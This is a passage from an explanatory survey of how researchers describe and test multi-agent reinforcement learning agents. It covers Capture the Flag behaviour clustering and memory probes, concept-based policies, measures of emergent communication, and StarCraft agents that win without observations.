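Both 2026 studies use games with two clearly labelled actions, which makes cooperation easy to count. One could still measure something like r in Gathering by comparing how often an agent fires after its rival has shot at it with how often it fires otherwise. A large difference would suggest retaliation. If there were no difference, the agent might be clearing the way to the apples.

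## Capture the Flag: sorting behaviour into types and reading the networks' memory

For every measure of aggression and cooperation in these games, a researcher first decided what to count. DeepMind's study of Capture the Flag, a team contest inside the video game Quake III Arena, relied less on such decisions. Its researchers used software to sort the agents' play into types, and searched the agents' networks for facts about the game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) first described the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, and *Science* published a later version in 2019.

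### The game and the human players

Two teams of two play for five minutes in a maze of rooms or on open, hilly ground. A player scores by taking the flag from the other team's base and bringing it home while their own team's flag is safe there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The map changes from game to game, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one layout.

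Fifteen times a second, each agent received the screen image and chose one of 540 combinations of movements. Thirty agents trained together, usually with teammates and opponents of similar skill. A game lasts 4,500 steps but has only one result, and agents rewarded only for that result learned nothing. Each agent therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. A slower process adjusted these tables to favour winning. When an agent fell too far behind another, it copied the stronger agent's network and table, sometimes with small random changes. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play.

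In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than the pairs of people they faced. The agents reacted faster (in 258 milliseconds against 559, by one measure) and hit with 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for people. To find out how much these advantages mattered, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (*Capture the Flag*, 2019) tested agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21 per cent of their games against the delayed agents.

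Two professional games testers won 25 per cent of games when the map changed every game. On a single fixed map, they could win consistently after six hours of practice, because they had worked out which routes the agents preferred and avoided those routes. The agents evidently had habits that the overall win rate did not show, and they did not change these habits enough to stop opponents exploiting them.

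### From event counts to clusters

The simplest descriptions use categories defined by hand. DeepMind counted how often players captured, picked up and recovered flags, and how often they tagged opponents. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as human players did but interacted with the flags more, so more frequent tagging cannot explain their success.

A researcher could define a tactic in the same way. "Defending the base", for example, might mean staying in the home base for ten seconds while an opponent is nearby. Anyone can check such a definition, but it would also count an agent that was stuck in a corner, and it has the same blind spot as OpenAI's event counts. DeepMind's best-known categories came from clustering instead:

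1. The researchers recorded 1,000 games for each version of the agent they studied. It played alongside a copy of itself against two scripted opponents.
2. They cut the games into two-second clips and described every step with 56 yes-or-no features, such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and where the flags were.
3. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, from which a second network tried to rebuild the clip. Similar clips tended to get similar numbers.
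4. A statistical program sorted the clips into 32 clusters on the basis of these numbers.
5. The researchers gave names to clusters that they could interpret.

Three of the named behaviours were "home base defence", "opponent base camping" (waiting in the other team's base for the flag to reappear) and "teammate following". Teammate following became common midway through training and then almost disappeared. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline to the agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way.

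The opponents in these recordings were always the same scripted players, so they cannot explain the change. But the agents' internal rewards were changing too. The reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. Base defence became more common as that penalty grew. Agents might have stopped following because their rewards favoured other activities. Retraining them with the early rewards held fixed would show whether following still disappears.

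It is also unclear whether the agents were following each other. Two agents that independently take the same route home would stay close together and could easily end up in the "following" cluster. To test this, one could steer the lead agent off its usual route and see whether the other goes with it.

The clustering also depended on the researchers' choices. They selected the 56 features, so the program could not find a tactic that those features didn't capture. They also chose the number of clusters. Base defence might have merged with other kinds of waiting if they had chosen ten, or split into several tactics if they had chosen 100. A cluster that persists when the feature list and the number of clusters change is more likely to reflect the agents' play, although its persistence doesn't show that it has been named correctly.

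### Reading facts from memory

For their third kind of description, DeepMind's researchers examined the networks themselves. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, including "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 facts. For each fact they trained a probe, which took a weighted sum of the activity of the network's memory units and converted it into a probability. If a probe could recover a fact accurately enough, Jaderberg and colleagues said the agent had "knowledge" of it.

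The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it gives a higher probability to a moment when a fact was true than to a moment when it was false, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a weaker agent trained by self-play. Facts about the agent's own base became readable before facts about tagging and the teammate. The researchers also found single units that tracked one fact, such as whether the teammate was holding a flag.

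They counted a unit as tracking a fact if it classified more than 97 per cent of steps correctly. This standard is weak for rare facts. If a fact is true on only 2 per cent of steps, a unit that never responds will be right 98 per cent of the time and meet the standard. The probe scores do not have this problem.

"Knowledge" in this sense means that a fact is available in the network, though it may play no part in choosing actions. The game shows the status of the flags on the screen, so a network that retains some of the picture may retain their status too. DeepMind also trained the networks on two side tasks, predicting rewards and controlling how the pixels change, which could have led them to store facts that the policy never uses.

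To show that a fact encoded in a network affects its behaviour, someone has to change that fact inside the network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses such a test on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Experimenters altered the network's internal activity so that a probe decoded a different board position, and the predicted moves shifted towards those legal in that position.

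In Capture the Flag, one could choose a moment when the agent's teammate has no flag and, without changing the screen, alter the agent's memory until the probe indicates that the teammate has one. If the agent then stopped heading for the flag or went to escort its teammate, this stored information would be influencing its choices. Any change to the memory might affect the agent's behaviour, so an equally large change in a random direction would be a useful control.

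The game would also have to continue afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents, points out that one altered action changes the history that every later decision depends on. An experimenter who looks only at the next action may miss most of the effect, because the other players will respond to it.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where a network uses a fact. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a single agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Probes read the agent's plans more accurately from later layers, yet changing the plans worked very well at the first layer. The researchers suggest that the agent forms a plan in the first layer and then refines it. To steer this agent, they had to make the changes four times as strong as the probes' own weights, which may have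 pushed the network's activity outside its usual range.

### A partner's abilities in the memory of a cook

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used comparison groups to investigate why a fact becomes readable. Their agents played Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do.

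The researchers then probed the agents' memory for the speeds of 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than chance, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. They worked best on agents that had trained with many partners and could direct them, and much worse on agents that had trained with the same variety but could not give directions. This supports the paper's claim that agents build up information about a partner when they can act on it.

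However, the probes also became more accurate during the episode for agents that had trained with only one partner and so had never needed to tell fast partners from slow ones. Their memory probably carried the information because it keeps some trace of recent events, and a fast partner leaves a different trace from a slow one. Comparing groups can therefore show that training strengthens a trace, but memory can also contain a trace that the agent never uses.

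The agents' behaviour is better evidence that they use the information in their memory. Agents trained with many partners tended to give each partner the job it was faster at, and did so more reliably than agents trained with a single partner or agents without memory. A natural test would combine the two approaches by altering an agent's memory so that a slow server appears fast. If the probes have found the information that guides the agent, the agent should start telling that partner to serve.

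### Separate codes for the team and its members

Clustering has meanwhile become less dependent on features chosen by hand. Omidshafiei and colleagues, whose program roughly recovered four of the hide-and-seek stages, gave it only the recorded states and actions. It had no access to rewards, to the agents' networks or to any record of which policy had produced which recording. It works like this:

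1. One network reads a whole recording and produces a short list of numbers for the team, the joint code. Another produces an individual code for each agent.
2. A third network tries to predict each agent's action from the current state and that agent's individual code. It can do this well only if the code captures how this agent's play differs from other play in the same situation.
3. Training penalises individual codes that are hard to predict from the joint code, which ties the two levels together.
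4. A second penalty encourages the joint codes to gather into a limited number of groups.

Writing τ for the recording, z for the joint code and zᵢ for agent i's code, training maximises

Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) − β [Σ KL(q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z)) + KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))].

The first sum runs over time steps and agents, and is higher when the predicted actions are more accurate. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the codes inferred from a recording (q) with the codes expected without seeing it (p). β sets the weight of the two penalties.

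In one test, two agents could each go to region A or region B. Both earned 1 point per step if they were both in A or if one was in each region. They earned nothing if both were in B or if either stayed outside. Across 50 training runs, each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others. This would allow four combinations, but the joint codes formed only three main clusters, with none for the unrewarded combination of both agents in B.

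In one of these runs, the pair kept switching between two of the clusters. The individual codes showed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept changing regions between training updates. The pair's reward would not reveal this, because it is the same for all three successful combinations.

The fourth cluster could be missing because the agents watch each other and avoid meeting in B, or because each has learned a fixed destination and training discouraged the pair from settling on B–B. Cross-play could distinguish these explanations by pairing agents from different runs that both usually go to B, since one of them would have to change course to avoid meeting there.

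An analyst still has to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins, look at the recordings and choose a description. Omidshafiei and colleagues showed one way to check such a description, using a game with three agents and three hills. They divided the recordings into five equal groups according to how far apart the agents finished. A simple classifier that received only the joint code chose the right group 54 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The codes therefore contain a good deal of information about how far the agents spread out. But the researchers chose this property themselves, and another might describe the same clusters better.

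### Policies built from named concepts

Grupen reversed the order and chose the names before training. In a concept-based policy, one part of the network estimates a list of facts, such as each agent's position and whether a cook is carrying soup. A second part chooses the action from those estimates alone. Training minimises

L = L(reward) + λ L(concepts),

where the second term measures errors in the estimates, using correct answers from the simulator, and λ sets how much they count. Because every decision passes through the list, an experimenter can replace one estimate with a fixed value and see how much reward the team loses.

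Most of the tests took place in a simulated kitchen. In one layout, a counter separated two cooks so that neither could make soup alone. When Grupen overrode all of each cook's estimates about its teammate, the reward fell almost to zero for every policy. In an open kitchen with two sets of ingredients and tools, the average drop in reward was smaller because some pairs worked independently.

Grupen then overrode the estimates one at a time for a pair that did coordinate. The reward fell only when Grupen overrode the teammate's orientation. As with the pendulum predator, unfamiliar input might have caused the drop, so Grupen repeated the test with orientations the agents had often met in normal play, and the reward still fell. But when Grupen retrained agents without orientation on the list, they came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Orientation was therefore one of several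 cues the agents could use, and the list helped determine which one they learned to use.

To find the "lazy" agents, Grupen overrode what each agent estimated about itself. Doing this to a cook that never moved did not hurt the team's performance. The same test could help show whether the motionless "blockers" in the pursuit games contribute to their team, because a predator that needs to wait in a particular place should become less useful if its estimate of its own position is wrong.

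The method also identified roles in a simpler, grid-based version of Capture the Flag. At the point in training when the red team began to win, overriding one red agent's estimates hurt the team only if they were about that agent itself, one of the blue players or the red flag. Overriding the other red agent's estimates hurt the team whichever player or flag they were about. Grupen concluded that the first agent was defending and the second attacking, and a recording of their play supported this.

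The most interesting result came from Clean Up, a game in which fruit grows only if somebody cleans a river. Overriding certain estimates made agents 1 and 2 earn less, stand idle more often and stay closer together, as if they had been coordinating and no longer could. Grupen then recorded how each override changed every agent's reward, and used a statistical method to link overrides with similar effects. The method found no links involving agent 1's estimates about agent 2, or agent 2's about agent 1. Instead, agent 1 relied on its estimates of the river's pollution and of the orientation of agent 4, which did the cleaning. It used these to decide when to collect the fruit that grew where agent 4 had been. When the estimates were unreliable, agent 1 ran into agent 2 and got in its way.

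This is a convincing example of an accident that looked like coordination, but the links alone would not establish that. They connect overrides with similar outcomes, which may have different causes, and there were many more overrides than agents whose rewards could be used to distinguish them. The recording of the collision is an important part of the evidence.

### How far the analyst's choices go

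Training agents on a list of concepts changes the agents as well as the analyst's description of them. Ordinary networks may come to encode a fact because it helps them earn reward, but Grupen's agents were trained to estimate every fact on the list. Studying them can show which of these facts they use, but not whether the facts would have appeared without the extra training. With λ at 0.5 or below, the agents earned about as much reward as ordinary ones, but with λ at 5 or above, they earned almost none in most of the kitchens. Teams with similar rewards may still use different strategies, so a finding about a concept-based team may not apply to an ordinary team that scores just as well.

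An estimate can also contain more than its name suggests. For example, a network might use tiny variations in "teammate's position" to encode information about a cooking pot. Grupen tested for this in Clean Up by replacing every estimate with the true value, which would remove any hidden information. Reward fell only slightly, so the names were mostly accurate.

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the network develop its own concepts while it learned to play the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent compresses its history into a few unnamed concepts and uses only these to estimate the value of its possible actions. Extra training encourages the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observations. The researchers then work out what each concept means by tracing it back to parts of the observation. They report that the agents perform competitively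 with those trained by other methods.

A good score does not show that the researchers named the concepts correctly. A drop in the win rate after someone overrode a concept would not show this either, since every decision has to pass through the concepts. If a concept labelled "enemy health" really tracked distance to the enemy, overriding it could lose just as many games.

A concept's name is better supported when overriding the concept's value changes behaviour in the way you would expect from the name. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports such a test in a game of tag between two teams of two. One concept, "Range", was meant to indicate whether an opponent was close enough to tag. When the researchers forced it to 1, the agents attempted to tag far more often. Another concept, "Target", indicated which opponent an agent was going after,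 and forcing both teammates to have the same target made them win less often.

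## Messages between agents: signals that nobody uses

A message may have no effect on the agents that receive it, just as a fact that a probe finds in a network's memory may have no effect on what the agent does. In many experiments, agents can send each other symbols with no preset meaning. If an agent sends one symbol before turning left and another before turning right, an observer will naturally conclude that it is announcing its plans, even though its partners may be ignoring the symbols.

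Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages change what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures then in use and found that most covered only positive signalling.

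Both requirements are easier to study with a message channel than with pursuers' movements, because a symbol affects the game only through the agents that receive it, while a pursuer's movement also affects the prey.

### Measuring signalling and listening

The usual measure of signalling is speaker consistency, which comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the version that Lowe and colleagues use, it is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

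SC = Σ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

Suppose an agent sends messages A and B equally often. After A it takes action 1 four times in five, and after B it takes action 2 four times in five. The combinations A–1 and B–2 then have a probability of 0.4 each, the other two have 0.1 each, and every message and action has an overall probability of 0.5. So

SC = 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

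If the message always revealed the action, the score would be ln 2, or about 0.693. The calculation does not involve the receiver.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC, a variant of which Jaques and colleagues developed at the same time. It uses the same formula, but a is now the receiver's action, and the experimenter chooses the message. In each test game, the experimenter keeps everything else the receiver observes (o) fixed, feeds it every possible message in turn, and reads the probability of each action from its policy. This gives

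p(a, m) = π(a | o, m) × p(m),

where π is the receiver's policy and p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m. The experimenter calculates the mutual information for each game separately and then averages over games.

If the two messages are equally likely, and the receiver takes action 1 with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, the arithmetic is the same as before and the CIC is 0.193. If it takes action 1 with probability 0.8 after either message, then p(1, A) = 0.4, which equals p(1) × p(A), so the logarithm is zero. The logarithm is also zero for the other three combinations, so the CIC is zero.

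The calculation treats each game separately because pooling games can hide a receiver's responses to messages. For example, a receiver might answer A with action 1 and B with action 2 in half of all games, and do the reverse in the other half because the payoffs are different. It responds to every message, but if the experimenter pools the games, all four combinations of message and action are equally common and the score is zero. Lowe and colleagues found this flaw in the message version of instantaneous coordination, the measure that Grupen and colleagues applied to their pursuers' actions. Pooling can also produce the opposite error when both agents respond to the same payoffs, as it did for chasers with a common prey.

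### Messages that predicted the next action

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on what they call matrix communication games. In each round, both agents see a table of payoffs for every combination of actions. Each agent in turn sends one message, without penalty, and then both act at the same time. The smallest games had two actions per agent and four possible messages. The agents' interests only partly overlapped.

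When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. Each agent settled on one action, or cycled through the actions in games where one player's gain was the other's loss. The researchers suggest that adapting to each other's habits was easier for the agents than developing a code.

Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made the partner's next action harder to guess. The agents' messages now predicted their actions. Speaker consistency in the two-action games was about 0.2, roughly as high as in the four-times-in-five example, compared with 0.001 for random messages. A plot of two trained policies showed one agent clearly signalling what it would do next. An appealing explanation was that signalling helped the agents, because an agent that knows its partner's plan can choose a better reply.

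To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the agents under three other conditions. In the first, they replaced every message during training with a random one before it reached the partner. In the second, they left the part of the network that produced messages at its random starting values. In the third, they gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games | Mean reward, 2×2 games |
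|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

When the channel was scrambled, an agent's messages could not affect its partner or its own reward, yet they predicted its actions just as well as before. A benefit from communicating therefore cannot explain why the messages predicted the actions.

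The researchers also tested listening directly by changing the messages in 1,000 games. The change had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89.3 per cent of games with two actions, 97.9 per cent with four and 99.9 per cent with eight.

"Almost no effect", however, can include a sizeable effect. The formula gives a CIC of zero when messages have no effect, but the published values start at 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of messages, so the calculation probably added a constant. Lowe and colleagues counted a game as unaffected if its value was within 2 per cent of this minimum. If the constant is the only discrepancy, a message could shift the probability of an action from 39 to 61 per cent and the game could still count as unaffected. The rewards are stronger evidence that the messages made little difference. Agents that received real messages earned no more than agents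 that received random ones, so if they did listen, it did not noticeably help them.

### How the accident happens

In the normal set-up, one network produced both the action and the message. Its first layers processed the payoffs and fed the result to two final layers, one for each output. The final action layer can only draw straight boundaries through the space of internal activity, so for the network to choose well, the earlier layers must put games calling for action 1 on one side and games calling for action 2 on the other. Lowe and colleagues plotted the activity for 100 games and found this separation.

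The message layer takes the same activity as input and also divides it with straight boundaries. Even if these boundaries are random, most will have more "action 1" games on one side than on the other, so some messages will be more common before action 1. This is why an untrained message layer scored 0.171. It works like a crude probe, exposing information about the agent's next action that happens to be in the network.

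Speaker consistency fell sharply when the agents had a separate message network, which doesn't need to sort games by the agent's next action. Lowe and colleagues write that the consistency disappeared completely. That is nearly true of the two- and eight-action games, but about a quarter of it remained in the four-action games, and the shared layers cannot explain this remainder.

The receivers lost nothing by ignoring what the messages accidentally revealed about their partner's next action, because both agents could see all the payoffs, which already contained that information. When Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the partner's action with and without its message, the message made no significant difference.

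The same pattern appeared when the agents used a different learning algorithm and remembered the previous five rounds. Speaker consistency was 0.169 in normal two-action games, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that such accidental signals can arise wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, but they do not claim that the signals themselves are common.

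### Why blanking the channel is a poor test

Lowe and colleagues advise against testing whether agents listen to messages by switching the channel off after training and seeing if they do worse. The agents' networks could fail simply because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing messages carried no useful information.

Suppose a receiver's input has always included one of four messages, each of which adds the same amount to the network's internal sums. The receiver's choices don't depend on which message arrives, but the rest of the network has adjusted to that extra amount. A blank message removes it, which may cause the receiver to make poor choices and earn less reward. An experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the receiver had been using the information in the messages.

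Replacing one familiar message with another avoids most of this problem. A second option is to train new agents without a channel and compare their rewards with those of agents that had one. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) defines communication as meaningful if it increases expected return over that of agents trained without a channel. But this comparison can miss communication, since agents without a channel may reach the same reward by settling on a convention.

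The size of the weights that connect the messages to the receiver's network is conclusive only if they are all zero, because the receiver then cannot be using the messages. In the matrix games, these weights were about as large as the weights for the payoffs, even though the messages had little effect.

### Games that agents cannot win in silence

Agents had little need to communicate in the matrix games. In other games they cannot succeed without a message, so a rising reward is good evidence that they are communicating. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which a speaker and a listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener must give the sum of the two digits. A listener that ignores the symbols can be right only about one time in ten.

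With ordinary training, none of 50 pairs did better than that. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to anything and the listener ignores them (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). Neither agent can gain by changing alone. Even if the speaker's messages are slightly informative, the listener may still ignore them. Suppose a treasure is in the left-hand tunnel 60 per cent of the time, and a weak signal changes that probability to 55 or 65 per cent. The listener should go left in either case, so it has no reason to use the signal, and the speaker has no reason to improve it.

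Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training. One encouraged speakers to send different messages in different situations, and the other encouraged listeners to act differently after different messages. Every pair trained with both terms learned to communicate, compared with 98 per cent of pairs trained with only the speaker's term and 88 per cent with only the listener's. Because this training rewards signalling and listening directly, high scores for either would be weak evidence of communication. Accuracy on the sums is better evidence, because most ways of varying messages or actions would not improve it. Pairs trained with both terms got about 98 per cent of the sums right.

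The second game, Treasure Hunt, tested listening directly. One agent can find the treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but would have to search four tunnels. The best of 50 pairs without a channel earned a final reward of 13. Among pairs with a channel, 28 per cent beat that figure when trained without the extra terms, and 94 per cent did when trained with both.

In a typical successful pair, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 per cent of the time. Eccles and colleagues let each game run for 100 steps and then replaced every message with this symbol. The collector then took an average of 36.1 steps to get near the bottom of that tunnel, compared with 100.6 when the messages were unchanged. In the most successful pair, the time fell from 85.4 to 41.3 steps.

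This is much better evidence than a blanked channel would give, because the collector had often received the symbol before. The test also measures the effect on a whole journey, whereas the CIC, as Lowe and colleagues calculate it, covers only the next action. Repeating the test with a different symbol would have strengthened the evidence by showing that the collector goes wherever the symbol indicates, rather than just searching faster when the message stays constant.

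### Influence without information

Jaques and colleagues instead gave a speaker extra reward when its message changed the probabilities of another agent's actions, compared with the average over the messages it could have sent. Listeners learned how to act from the game's own rewards alone. Jaques and colleagues therefore argue that listeners would ignore a message unless it helped them, so influential messages must be useful.

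Their results fit this argument. In Clean Up and an apple-harvesting game, groups trained with the influence reward collected more apples for most of the training, and agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more. The second finding is only a correlation, and agents with more apples in reach may have more occasions to respond.

When Eccles and colleagues tried a similar reward in the digit game, none of 50 pairs learned to communicate. They point out that the speaker can earn such a reward without linking its messages to what it sees. For example, if a listener responds strongly to one symbol, the speaker gains by sending that symbol whatever digit it sees. The reward may therefore work only where listeners have another way of learning which messages to rely on.

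In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found that self-interested agents failed to make effective use of a channel whose symbols had no fixed meaning, while agents that cared about each other's rewards succeeded. The researchers suggested that language needs cooperation to emerge. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that, in a game that allows different degrees of conflict, agents can learn to communicate when their interests partly clash, and communicate more as their interests converge. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a message influences the receiver at the receiver's expense. Both would pass a listening test, so an experimenter has to check who gains from the receiver's response.

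### A recent claim of genuine communication

Some researchers still rely on weaker evidence. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) concludes that its agents learned "genuine" signalling and listening. Predators searched a grid for a stationary prey and could broadcast messages over a simulated radio link that sometimes failed. As evidence of listening, the study reports that average reward over five seeds was −2.55 for agents trained without messages and −1.11 for agents trained with them. It also describes one episode in which a predator found the prey and broadcast a message, and another predator immediately turned towards it.

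Training new agents without messages avoids the problem with blanking, but a difference in reward can still come from the training method as well as the messages. Hu and Krishnamachari trained their communicating agents with a new method of dividing credit for the team's reward, and this method helped by itself. When they replaced it with a standard one but kept the messages, the agents took 21.4 steps to finish a larger version of the task, compared with 19.7 with the new method. Older communicating agents needed 43.0 steps, while similar agents without messages needed 25.0.

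The evidence of signalling is that messages sent when a predator first saw the prey resembled one another more than other messages did. But each message comes from the same internal state that the predator uses to choose its action. Predators that have just seen the prey are probably in similar states, so their messages could be similar for the reason Lowe and colleagues discovered. A simple test would be to replay the episode with the turning predator, substitute a message from an episode in which nobody had found the prey, and see whether the second predator still turns.

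### What do the messages mean?

Even when agents pass a listening test, their messages may be hard to translate, because the agents in these games use arbitrary symbols rather than the ordinary words that language-model agents write to each other. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 publications on such languages and found that researchers most often measured meaning and less often measured how agents use their messages.

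The most popular measure is topographic similarity, which shows whether similar objects get similar messages. For each pair of objects, the researcher counts how many features differ and how many symbols differ between their messages, then computes the rank correlation between the two counts. If a red circle is "AX", a red square "AY" and a blue square "BY", the correlation is perfect. A language that gives every object an unrelated code would score about zero, even if listeners understood it perfectly.

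Another measure, context independence, is high when symbols and concepts correspond one to one. In the two-action matrix games, it was 0.408 for the agents' messages and 0.137 for random ones. By this measure the agents had the beginnings of a vocabulary, although their partners hardly responded to it. The same accident that can raise speaker consistency can evidently raise measures of meaning too.

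Many of these measures also need a list of correct labels for the things agents might be talking about. Peters and colleagues call this a significant limitation. They add that agents may succeed at a task even if their language doesn't capture the concepts a person would use. The survey leaves open what a good emergent language would look like.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automate part of the translation. Their agents play the Lewis game, in which a speaker describes an image and a listener has to pick it out from several candidates. The program works in four steps:

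1. It groups the images by one attribute, such as the first shape, and collects the messages for each group.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions vary together, it records them as a combination.
4. It discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, since these cannot distinguish one attribute from another.

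In one test, each image showed two shapes, such as a filled circle above a cross. One group of speakers used ten-symbol messages, but seven symbols never changed. The program linked the other three to the shapes. For example, they were 10-10-10 when both shapes were filled but different. No pattern corresponded to the shapes' relative positions, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that the messages did not convey them.

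The method does not fully support that conclusion. A symbol might indicate position differently for circles and squares, in which case no symbol would consistently mean "above". A direct test would offer the listener two images that differ only in the position of the shapes. If it chose correctly more often than chance, the messages must contain information about position.

The rules also predict parts of the message from the image better than they identify the image from the message, because the same symbol can appear for several kinds of image. The first of the three varying symbols was 12 for two empty circles, and also for empty squares and crosses, so a reader cannot tell from a 12 which shapes the speaker saw. The researchers had also removed any message that made up less than 15 per cent of a speaker's messages for a given combination of shapes and position. Since a single exception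 is enough to break a rule, removing them makes the language look more regular than it was.

The program produced its clearest rules for the languages describing shapes, with which listeners identified the right image only 24 to 36 per cent of the time. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95 per cent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The program still found 12 to 25 rules per speaker for the photographs, though one speaker's rules amounted to whole messages that each stood for a single attribute value, such as "skateboarding". Running the program again with the attributes shuffled among the photographs would show how many such rules arise by chance.

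In a message-only game, 95 per cent accuracy is strong evidence that listeners use something in the messages, but it doesn't indicate whether they use the patterns the program found, because the program examines only images and speakers' messages. To test one of these patterns, someone would have to edit a message, for instance by replacing the symbols linked to filled circles with those linked to filled squares, and see whether the listener now picks the squares.

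## StarCraft, Hanabi and simulated wrestling: what high scores did not show

Researchers have also made larger changes than editing a message. They have tested some of the field's most successful agents after taking away everything the agent sees, the partner it trained with, or the kind of opponent it is used to. Many people had taken these agents' scores as proof of skill, but some did well without information they were supposed to need, and others failed at tasks they appeared to have mastered.

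### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, sees only what is within a fixed distance and cannot send messages. The game's built-in program controls the enemy units. Winning usually takes tactics such as focus fire, in which the whole team attacks one enemy until it dies, or kiting, in which a unit draws enemies after it while staying out of reach.

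By 2022 the best training methods won nearly every battle in most StarCraft scenarios. When agents that each see only part of the field concentrate their fire, they appear to be adjusting to the enemy and to one another. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they were by training agents that received only the current time step and their own ID. Such a policy is called open-loop because it receives no information about what happens in the battle.

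They used two standard methods. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of the algorithm that trained the hide-and-seek agents, and QMIX combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. They tried QMIX only on scenarios that MAPPO had not completely solved without observations. As they describe the win rates, the main results were these:

| Scenario | Win rate without observations |
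|---|---|
| Four battles between matching armies, such as two stalkers and three zealots on each side | Indistinguishable from that of agents with full observations |
| 8 marines against 9, and 27 against 30 | Well below that of normal agents, but still high |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well |
| 5 marines against 6, 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots, 6 zealots against 24 zerglings in a corridor, and one mixed battle against a larger army | Neither method learned a good policy |

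A fixed timetable of actions can win because every battle in a scenario starts with the same units in the same places, and the enemy follows fixed rules. If nothing is random, the situation at step 12 depends only on what the team did in the first 11 steps. Repeating those actions leads to the same situation, so "agent 3 attacks enemy 2 at step 12" works as well as looking for enemy 2. If the starting state and the transition rule are deterministic, at least one of the best joint policies uses only the time step and the agent's identity.

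The open-loop agents still received some information about the battle. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, and attacking an enemy is on the list only when that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues left this list in place. A policy that strongly prefers "attack enemy 2" and otherwise moves right will therefore walk until enemy 2 is in range and then fire, which is a simple reaction to the battle. The agents won using the timestep and this rough indication of range, which takes far less skill than people had inferred from the win rates.

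The experiment also can't show that normal agents ignored what they saw, since they may have responded to the battle even where a fixed schedule of actions would have worked. Ellis and colleagues investigated this by training a second network to predict the value estimates of trained QMIX teams from incomplete information. With every feature of the battle hidden, the typical error was only about 4 to 12 per cent of the average estimate in all but one of the scenarios they tested. They took this as further evidence that observations hardly mattered.

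But a value estimate says how well the battle is likely to go, not which action is best. If most battles go to plan, the reward still to come shrinks at a predictable rate, and a clock will predict it well even for a team that needs its eyes to choose targets. The corridor battle illustrates the problem. The error there was about 8 per cent with everything hidden, yet neither method learned to win it without observations. (A suitable timetable may exist for the corridor and simply be hard to find.)

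Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, made three changes:

- It draws each team's unit types at random before every battle.
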